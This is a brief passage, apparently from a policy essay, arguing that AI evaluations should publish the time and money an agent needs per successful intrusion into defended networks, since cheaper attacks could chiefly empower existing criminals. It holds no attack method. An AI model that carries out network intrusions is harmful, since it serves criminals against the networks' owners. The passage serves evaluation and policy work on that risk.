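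Current tests measure the last of these better than they measure the number of attacks. Developers could cheaply fill that gap by publishing how much time and money an agent needs for each successful intrusion into a network that people are defending. A tenfold fall in the time and money needed might do more damage through ordinary criminals than a new ability would through novices, because criminals already attack every day and know how to make money from break-ins.
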